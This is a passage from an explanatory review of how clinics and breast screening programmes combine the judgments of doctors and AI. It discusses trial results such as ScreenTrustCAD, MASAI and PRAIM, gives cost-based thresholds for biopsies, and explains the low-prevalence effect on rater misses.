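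But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset, so these results don't support adding humans to make a good AI more accurate. Berger and colleagues argue that the tree provides the human approval that law and public trust often require, with less work and fewer errors than a human vote. A hospital that adopts the tree should know how much accuracy it is giving up for that approval.

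It is also hard to tell from the accuracy gains how many more melanomas the tree caught. Only 20 of the 100 images in each melanoma test showed melanoma, so calling every lesion harmless would have scored 80%. Berger and colleagues set the AI's threshold to maximise the tree's plain accuracy, in which a missed melanoma counts the same as a needless biopsy.

The clinic can choose a different threshold. If it sets the threshold so low that the AI flags everything, a lesion needs a flag from only one human, because the AI always supplies the second. If it sets the threshold so high that the AI flags nothing, both humans must flag the lesion. Suppose two dermatologists each flag 83% of melanomas and 17% of harmless lesions, and err independently. With the lowest threshold, the group would catch 97% of melanomas but flag 31% of harmless lesions. With the highest, it would catch 69% of melanomas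 and flag 3% of harmless lesions.

At these extremes, the AI contributes no information about the lesion. Thresholds in between use its judgment, and in every dataset at least one gave both a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate than the three-human majority. A clinic worried about missed melanomas could therefore choose a threshold that favours sensitivity without retraining its dermatologists.

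### Compared with AI advice

Hospitals more commonly show the AI's answer to a doctor, who then decides. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared this arrangement with the tree on ten datasets. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It needed a second human in 22% to 49% of cases in nine of the datasets, and in 20% of cases in the tenth, which involved expert colonoscopists.

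The gains were smaller in some of the medical datasets.

| Task | Doctors | Gain over AI advice, in points (95% interval) | Cases needing a second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, 196 images | 109 | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| Skin cancer, 24 images | 20 | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 10 | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 11 | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |

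The tree also used more human labour, since only one person judged each case in the advice arrangement. A fairer test would give some of the advised doctors' cases to a second advised doctor too. A hospital with expert colonoscopists would have to decide whether about two more correct diagnoses per hundred cases are worth twenty more readings.

The tree was still clearly better in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained AI advice, including one with dermatologists. It did worse in three, all from a task where people had to spot fake hotel reviews and were right only 51% of the time without help. Raters who are guessing can't usefully break ties, so a clinic should measure its raters' accuracy before letting them settle disputes.

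The tree does better mainly because people who see AI advice rarely change their minds. The table uses the average rates from the ten datasets to estimate how many disputes each method would settle correctly in 100 decisions.

| Who settles the dispute | AI was right (21) | Human was right (13) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's answer | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
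| A second human | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Nobody; the AI's answer always stands | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

When the AI was correct, second humans sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who had first answered wrongly switched to its answer. But on these averages, second humans did no better than always siding with the AI would have. The tree increased advised people's lead over the AI alone in datasets where they were more accurate, and narrowed the gap where they were less accurate.

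In the worked example, the humans' accuracy is 0.75 and the AI's is 0.85. If the humans accepted the AI's advice at the datasets' average rates when they disagreed with it (34% when it was right and 20% when it was wrong), their accuracy would be 0.80. To match the tree's 0.881 while still accepting only 20% of wrong advice, they would have to accept about 72% of correct advice. Berger and colleagues built a model on this reasoning, and it correctly predicted which method would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons.

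Pooling may sometimes work even when people have seen AI advice. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which people without AI were right 67.8% of the time. A majority vote raised this only to 70.5%, although three independent judges of that accuracy would have reached 75.6%. People who had AI help during the task were more accurate, made more varied errors and gained more from pooling.

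The AI may have mainly corrected errors that most people made, leaving those that differed from person to person. This is a useful exception, since shared advice is expected to make people's errors more alike. It would not protect a group whose members had all read the same persuasive wrong answer.

### Placing the experts

A clinic with one senior dermatologist and several less experienced doctors has to decide who judges first. Berger and colleagues tested how much skill matters in each position, using five of the studies in *Beyond AI advice*. In these five, the same people had judged cases with and without advice. They divided people into three equal groups by accuracy without AI. The table shows how many percentage points the tree gained or lost compared with giving AI advice to the same first person.

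| First human | Low-skilled tiebreaker | Middling tiebreaker | Highly skilled tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middling | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Highly skilled | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

The tree did slightly worse than advice when the tiebreaker was low-skilled, no matter who judged first, but much better when the tiebreaker was highly skilled, especially if the first human was weak. Berger and colleagues therefore recommend reserving experts for disputed cases.

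This order saves the expert's time. It does not affect accuracy, because the tree's answer is always the majority vote of the two humans and the AI. Suppose a general practitioner has an accuracy of 0.75, a dermatologist 0.9 and an AI 0.85, with independent errors. The tree's accuracy is 0.93 in either order, but the dermatologist sees every lesion if she judges first and only 32.5% of them if she breaks ties. The clinic would thus get more accurate diagnoses than the dermatologist gives alone, using about a third of her time.

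However, her accuracy on disputed lesions would probably be below 0.9, because they are harder than average. The tiebreakers in these studies also didn't know they were settling a dispute. A dermatologist who knows that a colleague and an AI disagreed about every lesion she receives might look more carefully, or might order biopsies too readily. A trial in a working clinic would have to measure this.

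The order of judgments also determines which errors the clinic can notice. The general practitioner and the AI would both be wrong on 3.75% of lesions, and the dermatologist would never see those lesions if she only broke ties. If she judged first, the other two would still outvote her, but the clinic would have her dissent on record and could review those lesions. For a rare and dangerous diagnosis, that record might justify the extra cost of having her judge every case.

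### When the AI is wrong

When the AI is wrong, the tree gets the right answer only if both humans are right. If each human is right 75% of the time, that happens 56% of the time, so patients whom the AI misdiagnoses would do better with a single doctor who never consulted it. In the ten datasets, the tree was likewise less accurate on cases the AI got wrong, trailing people with AI advice by 11.9 points and people without AI by 17.2 points.

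Tiebreakers rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time, while people with AI advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The advised people had already found the right answer and only had to keep it, whereas the tiebreakers started afresh on cases that had misled the AI and were probably difficult for people too. The tiebreakers had not seen the AI's answer, so their lower rate does not mean they were more gullible.

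The tree still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and in those cases the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people. If these differences stayed the same, the tree would be more accurate than advised people with any AI that was right more than about 53% of the time. But a model that is right on 90% of all lesions may be right on only 40% of pale melanomas. The tree would then be the worse choice for patients with pale melanomas, and this wouldn't show up in the average. Clinics should check the AI's accuracy separately for each serious diagnosis.

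Cases in which the first human and the AI make the same mistake never reach the second human. In the example with humans at 0.75 accuracy and an AI at 0.85, independent errors would make both of them wrong on 3.75% of cases. If they were both wrong on 10% instead, the tree's accuracy would fall from 0.881 to 0.85, no better than the AI alone, even if the tiebreaker's errors remained independent. Disputes would also fall from 32.5% of cases to 20%, so the tree would appear to run more smoothly.

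A low rate of disagreement is therefore not evidence that the tree is working well. A clinic could send a random sample of the cases where the human and the AI agreed to a second human and, where possible, compare the diagnoses with biopsies or follow-up. This would show how common shared errors are, but a small sample would catch few of them in time to help the patients.

Choosing the right AI can prevent some of these errors. A model trained on dermatologists' labels will tend to make the same mistake as a dermatologist who calls a pale melanoma harmless. An equally accurate model trained on biopsy results would probably help more, because its diagnosis would differ more often from the dermatologist's when the dermatologist is wrong.

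## Two readers and AI in breast screening programmes

Breast screening is the best place to study pooled human and AI judgments on real patients. In many European programmes, two radiologists already read every mammogram separately, and if they disagree, a discussion or a further reader settles the case. An AI can join as another reader. The programmes are very large. About 2.1 million women attend each year in the UK, according to Zhang (2026), writing for the news agency Xinhua. Fewer than 1% of mammograms there show signs of cancer, and the radiologists read at this natural prevalence, unlike the readers of most test sets. Because the programmes invite women back every few years, many of the cancers that every reader missed are eventually found.

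### One mammogram, step by step

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the screening procedure at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. Each woman has two X-ray views taken of each breast. Two radiologists examine the images without knowing each other's opinion. If both find them normal, she gets a letter saying so. If either sees something suspicious, two radiologists (not necessarily the same two) discuss the images and decide whether to recall her. If recalled, she has further imaging, such as ultrasound, and then a biopsy if the suspicion remains.

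Out of 1,000 women, one or both radiologists flag about 74. Because one radiologist's flag is enough at this stage, two readers catch more cancers than a single reader would, but their false alarms also add up. About 60% of the flags are dismissed after discussion, and the remaining 29 women are recalled. Seven of them have a biopsy, and four or five turn out to have cancer.

Germany holds a consensus conference of at least the two original readers and a head radiologist. In England, local practice varies. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied two London centres. One sent mammograms to arbitration only when the readers disagreed (3.9% of mammograms), and the other sent every proposed recall (11.3%).

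An interval cancer is one that a woman or her doctor finds between a clear screen and her next one. The table gives rates per 1,000 screens for double reading without AI. The German figures come from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), and the Norwegian figures from *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI) on screening mammograms*.

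| | Recalled | Cancers found | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm hospital | 29 | 4.5 | – |
| Twelve German sites | 38 | 5.7 | – |
| Two London centres | 42 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| One Norwegian hospital | – | 5.7 | 1.6 |

These rates can't be used to rank the programmes. England screens women only every three years, which leaves more time for cancers to develop, and the Stockholm hospital screens women from the age of 40, when cancer is rarer.

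Not every interval cancer is a reading error. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even with hindsight, the radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). Better pooling of radiologists' opinions probably could not have found most of the others.

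### Cancers that arbitrators dismiss

Warren and colleagues had records for 45,602 women, with 39 months of follow-up. They took the original two readers' decisions and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases afresh.

One or both of the original readers had flagged 403 women who had cancer or developed it during follow-up. The new arbitrators dismissed 56 of them, or 14%. Of these, 13 had interval cancers and 17 had cancers that the programme found at the next screening round. The original process had recalled the other 26 and detected their cancers at the time. The new arbitrators would have sent those women home, so the outcome evidently depends a good deal on who arbitrates.

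Arbitration also spared about 2,300 healthy women a recall, roughly forty for each cancer it dismissed. This trade-off may be reasonable, but a programme can only judge it by following up both the women whom arbitrators recall and those they don't.

### ScreenTrustCAD: AI as a reader

Dembrower and colleagues' Stockholm trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested whether AI could replace one of the two radiologists. Two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to discussion, where the radiologists could see the AI's score and the areas it had marked. Because all three read every woman's mammograms, the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same women.

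| First-stage readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing the second radiologist with the AI lost eight cancers that only that radiologist had flagged and gained nineteen that only the AI had flagged. The net gain of eleven is small (4%, 95% confidence interval 0% to 9%), but the trial is good evidence that the replacement did not reduce detection. The AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls. However, it missed 23 that at least one radiologist had flagged, and radiologists still decided whom to recall.

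For every 100,000 women, the replacement would save 100,000 readings and add about 1,560 discussions. But each reading takes only 30 to 60 seconds, and *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* found that halving the number of readings would reduce radiologists' total workload at Norwegian breast centres only slightly or moderately.

The trial cannot show whether replacing a radiologist with the AI leads to fewer interval cancers. Two radiologists and the AI checked every woman, so the trial could not compare women checked by only two radiologists with women checked by only one radiologist and the AI.

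### MASAI: AI that sorts and advises

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk and sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, so it replaced the second reader only where cancer seemed unlikely. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that in an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, the difference in cancer detection between the AI-supported and control groups was not quite statistically significant. In the full trial, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and did 44% less reading.

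In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results, on interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

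The interval cancer rate with AI support was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. So MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with AI can safely read most mammograms, but only weak evidence that AI support prevents interval cancers.

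The rise in sensitivity should also be interpreted with care. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI support, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared as interval cancers. The extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%, even if the interval cancer rate had not changed.

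Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screen otherwise, so those women were treated earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those is overdiagnosis. The European panel regards the extra cancers as a benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But overdiagnosed cancers would also be small and would not have spread, so comparing the two groups' cancers at the next screening round would give better evidence.

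MASAI also cannot separate the effect of sorting from that of advice, because every woman in the AI group had both.

### PRAIM: AI in ordinary German practice

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, was much larger than the other two but was not randomised. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at the twelve German sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use software with AI support. The AI sorted cases by tagging over half as normal. It also gave advice through a "safety net". If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI rated highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

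The detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 when at least one radiologist used the software and 5.7 per 1,000 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was nearly the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 per 1,000 without it.

Those figures are statistical estimates that correct for how some radiologists used the AI software. They used it to get quickly through the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends entirely on the adjustment. The researchers checked the adjustment in several ways and got similar results, but it would not have been necessary in a randomised trial.

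More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, which would help show how many of the extra detections mattered.

### When only the AI flags a woman

When an AI spots a cancer that radiologists have overlooked, it helps the woman only if they then agree to recall her. Two studies besides ScreenTrustCAD added an AI to two human readers and recorded what happened to the women whom only the AI had flagged. They are *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) and *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast cancer* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023).

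| | AI-only flags | Recalled | Dismissed | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | 1,898 | 87 | 95% | 19 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 | 83% | 10 |
| Ng and colleagues | 2,606 | 70 | 97% | 24 |

Radiologists dismissed the great majority of these flags in all three studies. Most dismissals must have been correct, since very few women have cancer. But a later analysis of ScreenTrustCAD, described in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, suggests that the radiologists were harder to convince when the flag came from the AI.

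Of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, 14.2% were recalled after discussion, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. Of the women flagged by the AI alone, only 4.6% were recalled after discussion, but 22% of those recalled had cancer. Although two of the three readers had cleared the woman in both situations, 1,000 AI-only flags led to about ten cancer diagnoses, compared with about five for 1,000 flags from a lone radiologist. When both radiologists had flagged a woman and the AI had not, they recalled her 57.2% of the time, and just 2.5% of those recalled had cancer.

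If the radiologists had weighted flags in the discussion by how often each reader's flags had proved correct, they would have taken the AI's more seriously. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing made the radiologists more likely to dismiss the AI's flags. This pressure would be weaker in routine use with only one radiologist, so the trial may underestimate what the AI could add.

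The cancer counts leave out any cancers among the dismissed women, who had no biopsy. Ordinary follow-up will reveal some of these, but ScreenTrustCAD's interval cancer analysis is still to come. PRAIM has the same gap. Its radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the women with the other 1,156 alerts had cancer.

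### What became of the dismissed women

Warren and colleagues' study does have the follow-up. In a second comparison, Google's AI replaced the original second reader, and the pairs of arbitrators saw its markings. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together had flagged 65.4% of all the cancers found within 39 months, compared with 55.7% for the two human readers. The arbitrators removed almost all of this advantage, bringing the figures to 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers.

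In total, the arbitrators overruled about 2,400 of the AI's recalls, and 93 of the women involved (3.9%) had cancer. The programme detected 13 of these cancers at the time, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round. Excluding the first 13, about 3.4% of the women whose AI recalls were overruled were later diagnosed with cancer, compared with 0.8% of all women whose screening had found nothing.

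This does not mean the arbitrators should have recalled all 2,400, because that would have produced about 25 false alarms for each cancer, compared with between four and five under ordinary double reading at these centres. Many of the 93 cancers might also have been missed after a recall. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the women, and for 36 of them the AI had marked only the wrong places. A radiologist who examined the marked area would have found nothing there and might reasonably have sent the woman home.

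For the other 48, the AI had marked at least one cancer correctly. Sometimes it had also marked harmless areas, which may have made the correct mark less convincing. The arbitrators could also compare the images with earlier mammograms, which this AI did not analyse. About three quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all those in arbitration with AI. A shadow that has not changed in three years looks harmless and usually is. Warren and colleagues suggest that arbitrators would be less likely to wrongly dismiss an AI that used earlier images, gave a confidence level for each mark and raised fewer false alarms.

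Screening programmes could also collect a different kind of evidence instead of asking more people to look at the same X-ray. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which women with a clear mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9% were randomly assigned to have an MRI scan or not. The trial's main outcome is the number of advanced cancers in each group after 27 months.

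The type of cancer matters as well as the number. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were a slow-growing type. The AI missed thirteen cancers that radiologists found, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. In MASAI, by contrast, the AI group had fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous types (43 compared with 59). These numbers are too small to show whether AI mainly finds the least dangerous cancers.

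### What field trials add to reader studies

Virtual groups, such as those in the re-analysis of 101 American radiologists, rely on judgments that people made in a test. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support* shows how much a test can change those judgments. Radiologists in a reader study judged 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and flagged 59%. The radiologists who had read the same mammograms in real screening had flagged 34%. Sensitivity was higher in the test than in practice (84% versus 64%), and specificity was lower (67% versus 96%).

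Simulations also depend on assumptions about what arbitrators would have done. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, which replaced readers with AI in old records, assumed that arbitrators would be as accurate in new disagreements as in the original ones. The AI-only flags in ScreenTrustCAD make that assumption doubtful. The same problem affects estimates for the hybrid confirmation tree, whose tiebreakers did not know they were settling a dispute with an AI.

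*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's system in the background at twelve English sites, they had to reset its threshold because its scores differed too much from those in the earlier data.

None of these studies used lay raters. The closest to non-experts were the specially trained radiographers who read mammograms alongside radiologists in England, and they are qualified professionals. The trials therefore don't show whether a crowd could serve as a second reader. All of them also took place in organised screening, where women without symptoms have standard images taken, a recall leads promptly to better tests, and someone records the cancers that appear later. A clinic that sees a few suspicious moles a week has none of these ways to catch its mistakes.

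### Newer trials and decisions

Some programmes are moving towards fewer human readers. The Stockholm hospital has replaced one of its two readers with AI in routine screening, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). In a Spanish study of 31,301 women, no human read the mammograms that the AI rated low-risk, so radiologists read only 36% of the examinations. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 and recalls from 48 to 55. That is about seven more recalls for each extra cancer found.

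England is proceeding more cautiously. In November 2026 it launched EDITH, a £10 million trial that will include nearly 700,000 women over three years (figures from CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*). At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram, and Zhang reports that the health service will change its procedure only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the current method. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

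EDITH could settle the question about interval cancers that MASAI left open. MASAI recorded about 175 of these cancers, and EDITH would record about 2,100 if they occur at the rate seen in the two London centres. That would be enough to detect a 12% difference reliably if the trial compares two groups of similar size. Screens are three years apart, so the last of these cancers would appear about three years after the final woman's mammogram.

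## Disagreement over rare, serious cases

When raters disagree about a mole, a skin clinic must immediately choose a rule for combining their judgments, and that choice has large effects when melanoma is rare. The clinic can't wait, as a breast screening programme can, for interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) to show what its readers missed.

Suppose three raters independently judge 10,000 lesions, of which 50 are melanomas. Each rater flags 80% of melanomas and 10% of harmless lesions.

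| Flags needed for a biopsy | Melanomas missed | Needless biopsies |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 | 2,696 |
| Two (majority rule) | 5.2 | 279 |
| Three | 24.4 | 10 |

Compared with the majority rule, acting on a single flag finds 4.8 more melanomas and causes 2,418 more needless biopsies, or about 500 for each extra melanoma. The single-flag rule is therefore better only if missing a melanoma is worse than about 500 needless biopsies. Moving from unanimity to a majority adds 14 needless biopsies per extra melanoma found, so few people would object to that change.

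### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Let M be the harm of missing a melanoma, B the harm of a needless biopsy, and p the probability that a lesion is melanoma. Leaving the lesion alone does an average harm of p × M, and removing it does an average harm of (1 − p) × B. A biopsy is the better choice when

p/(1 − p) > B/M

If missing a melanoma is 100 times as bad as doing a needless biopsy, the clinic should do a biopsy whenever the odds of melanoma are higher than 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%.

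The votes supply the odds. Before anyone looks, they are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. Each flag multiplies them by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each clearance multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, which is the same as dividing by 4.5. One flag and two clearances give odds of 1 to 504, which is where the figure of 500 comes from. For n raters with sensitivity s and specificity c, and a prevalence of π, k flags justify a biopsy if

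π/(1 − π) × (s/(1 − c))ᵏ × ((1 − s)/c)ⁿ⁻ᵏ > B/M

The result depends heavily on specificity. If the same raters flagged only 2% of harmless lesions, a lone flag would give odds of 1 to 119, and far more clinics would want to act on it.

Adding raters also helps. If nine raters judge independently and a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the formula gives a quorum of four flags. The group would then miss about 0.15 melanomas and cause 83 needless biopsies, which is better than all three rules in the table unless a clinic cares only about avoiding biopsies. But this takes 90,000 readings, and real raters would do worse because they share many errors.

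Voting cannot determine the ratio of M to B, which depends on how fast a missed melanoma would grow, how soon someone would look again and how much the patient minds a scar. For the woman with the brown patch, the combined judgments favoured "harmless" by about 6.5 to 1, starting from even odds. A biopsy therefore makes sense if missing a melanoma is more than 6.5 times as bad as a needless scar, and almost anyone would agree that it is. If only 5% of such patches are melanomas, the odds in favour of "harmless" rise to about 124 to 1, and reasonable patients could choose differently.

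### Sending split cases to an expert

Suppose that a dermatologist settles every split vote. Her sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and her errors are independent of the raters'. She sees 2,711 lesions, about 27% of the total, which takes her nearly 23 hours at thirty seconds each. The clinic misses 2.8 melanomas, about half as many as under the majority rule, and does the same number of needless biopsies, 279.

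She can save much of that time, because her opinion doesn't always affect the decision. The table gives the number of harmless lesions per melanoma for each kind of split, before and after she looks. A biopsy is worthwhile if missing a melanoma is worse than doing that many needless biopsies.

| Raters' vote | Before she looks | If she flags it | If she clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flags, one clearance | 14 | 1.6 | 126 |
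| One flag, two clearances | 504 | 56 | about 4,500 |

A clinic that considers a miss 200 times as bad as a needless biopsy should remove every lesion with two flags without asking her, since it would do so even if she cleared the lesion. It should show her the lesions with one flag. A clinic that sets the ratio at 40 should show her the lesions with two flags and leave those with one, since it would not remove a lesion with one flag even if she agreed with the flag. A clinic that sets the ratio at 100 should show her both kinds.

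A project on trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, used experts in a similar way. Its online crowd could not reliably classify photographs on its own where the disease was rare. But skilled graders reread the images that the crowd flagged, and they needed to grade only 205 of the 1,150 images, according to *A Virtual Reading Center Model Using Crowdsourcing to Grade Photographs for Trachoma*.

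### Raters miss what they seldom see

These calculations assume that raters keep the same sensitivity however rare the disease is. But experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for pictures of tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did, as Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips recount in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*.

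It may also apply to rare varieties of a target, such as pale melanoma, a rare form of an already rare disease. In a game, players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*).

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe provide the best evidence from a working clinic in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary screening work of fourteen radiologists at an American hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 in a single session, knowing it was a study.

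| | Cancers missed | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Test session, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

In the test session, all six radiologists found the same seven of the fifteen cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were visible to radiologists who were looking for them. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the test session differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, only one radiologist read each inserted case. Changing only prevalence would be nearly impossible, because radiologists would notice if half their patients suddenly had cancer.

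When disease is rare, raters may demand more evidence before flagging a case, become worse at recognizing one, or both. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence made people much less willing to report a target but had no consistent effect on how well they could tell targets from everything else. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which suggests that some studies with weak results went unpublished. In the mammogram study, misses rose by 18 points while false alarms fell by only 7, so the radiologists may also have become less able to tell cancers from everything else.

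Expertise only partly protects against becoming reluctant to identify cases when they are rare. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, compared 25 novices with 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists. When participants learned after each answer whether it was right, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell a blast as the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals' shift was smaller. Without feedback, neither group changed much.

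Experts and novices may arrive at this reluctance differently. Trueblood and colleagues' *Disentangling prevalence induced biases in medical image decision-making* (2021) used a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches the threshold for one of two answers. In students, prevalence mainly affected the starting point, so they leaned towards the more likely answer before examining the cell. In 19 laboratory professionals, it had more effect on how they interpreted the cell. If that is right, telling an expert to keep an open mind may not help much. But Trueblood's slides (2022) list only 50% and 90% prevalence for the professionals, so this result may apply more to common targets than to rare ones.

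Rare cases aren't always missed more often. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts became more cautious about reporting fractures when they were rare, while novices reported them more readily. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, perhaps because the task was easy.

### Can pooling or feedback repair it?

A majority vote cannot undo a change that affects all the raters in the same way. Suppose three radiologists have the error rates from the mammogram study and err independently. Their majority would catch 96% of cancers and flag 18% of healthy women at the test-session rates, but catch only 78% and flag 10% at the rates from ordinary work. Marshall and colleagues recommend a low quorum for rare diseases to counter this kind of caution. At the ordinary-work rates, acting on a single flag would catch 97% of cancers but also flag 49% of healthy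 women.

Kunar and colleagues tested the single-flag rule with university students, who searched mammograms for a cancerous mass that the researchers pasted into 2% of the images. Students working alone missed more masses at this prevalence than when half of the images contained one. Twelve pairs then searched in separate rooms, and a flag from either student counted. After the students had a chance to correct accidental responses, no pair missed a mass at either prevalence.

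The improvement came from flagging more readily, as the pairs were not clearly better than individuals at telling cases with a mass from those without. Pairs who sat together and agreed on an answer were better at this, perhaps because one could point out what the other had missed. Both results come from an easy version of the problem, since the mass was obvious once a student looked at it.

An earlier experiment with images of luggage was less encouraging. Chen and Howe report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) that when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Whether a second rater helps depends on why the first one failed. Wolfe et al. (2024) found that errors in a search for letters were mostly random, and a second look can correct random errors. A second look adds little, though, if nobody on the panel would recognise a pale melanoma. The skin contest's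 crowd did much better than its top members on rare types of lesion, but some members had to know what those types looked like.

Feedback often makes the problem worse. When disease is rare, most feedback confirms that no disease was present, and Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case made people more reluctant to report a target. The exception is feedback on a set of cases in which disease is common. One series of experiments tested seven remedies, and only short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback reduced misses, though they also increased false alarms (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*).

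In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 DiagnosUs users sorted skin images into moles and melanomas in blocks of eighty. After a block with feedback, users were more likely to call a lesion a melanoma in the next block if half of the lesions had been melanomas, and less likely if a fifth had been. Blocks without feedback had no clear influence on the next one. Developers who train lay raters on a realistic set of images, made up mostly of moles, may therefore teach them to miss melanomas.

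Chen and Howe tried to keep the prevalence of targets high throughout. They had one person read each image instead of two and used the time saved to add images with known targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Readers flagged images more readily, but there was no convincing evidence that they were better at telling images with targets from those without than two readers would be. Chen and Howe advised against testing the method in a clinic.

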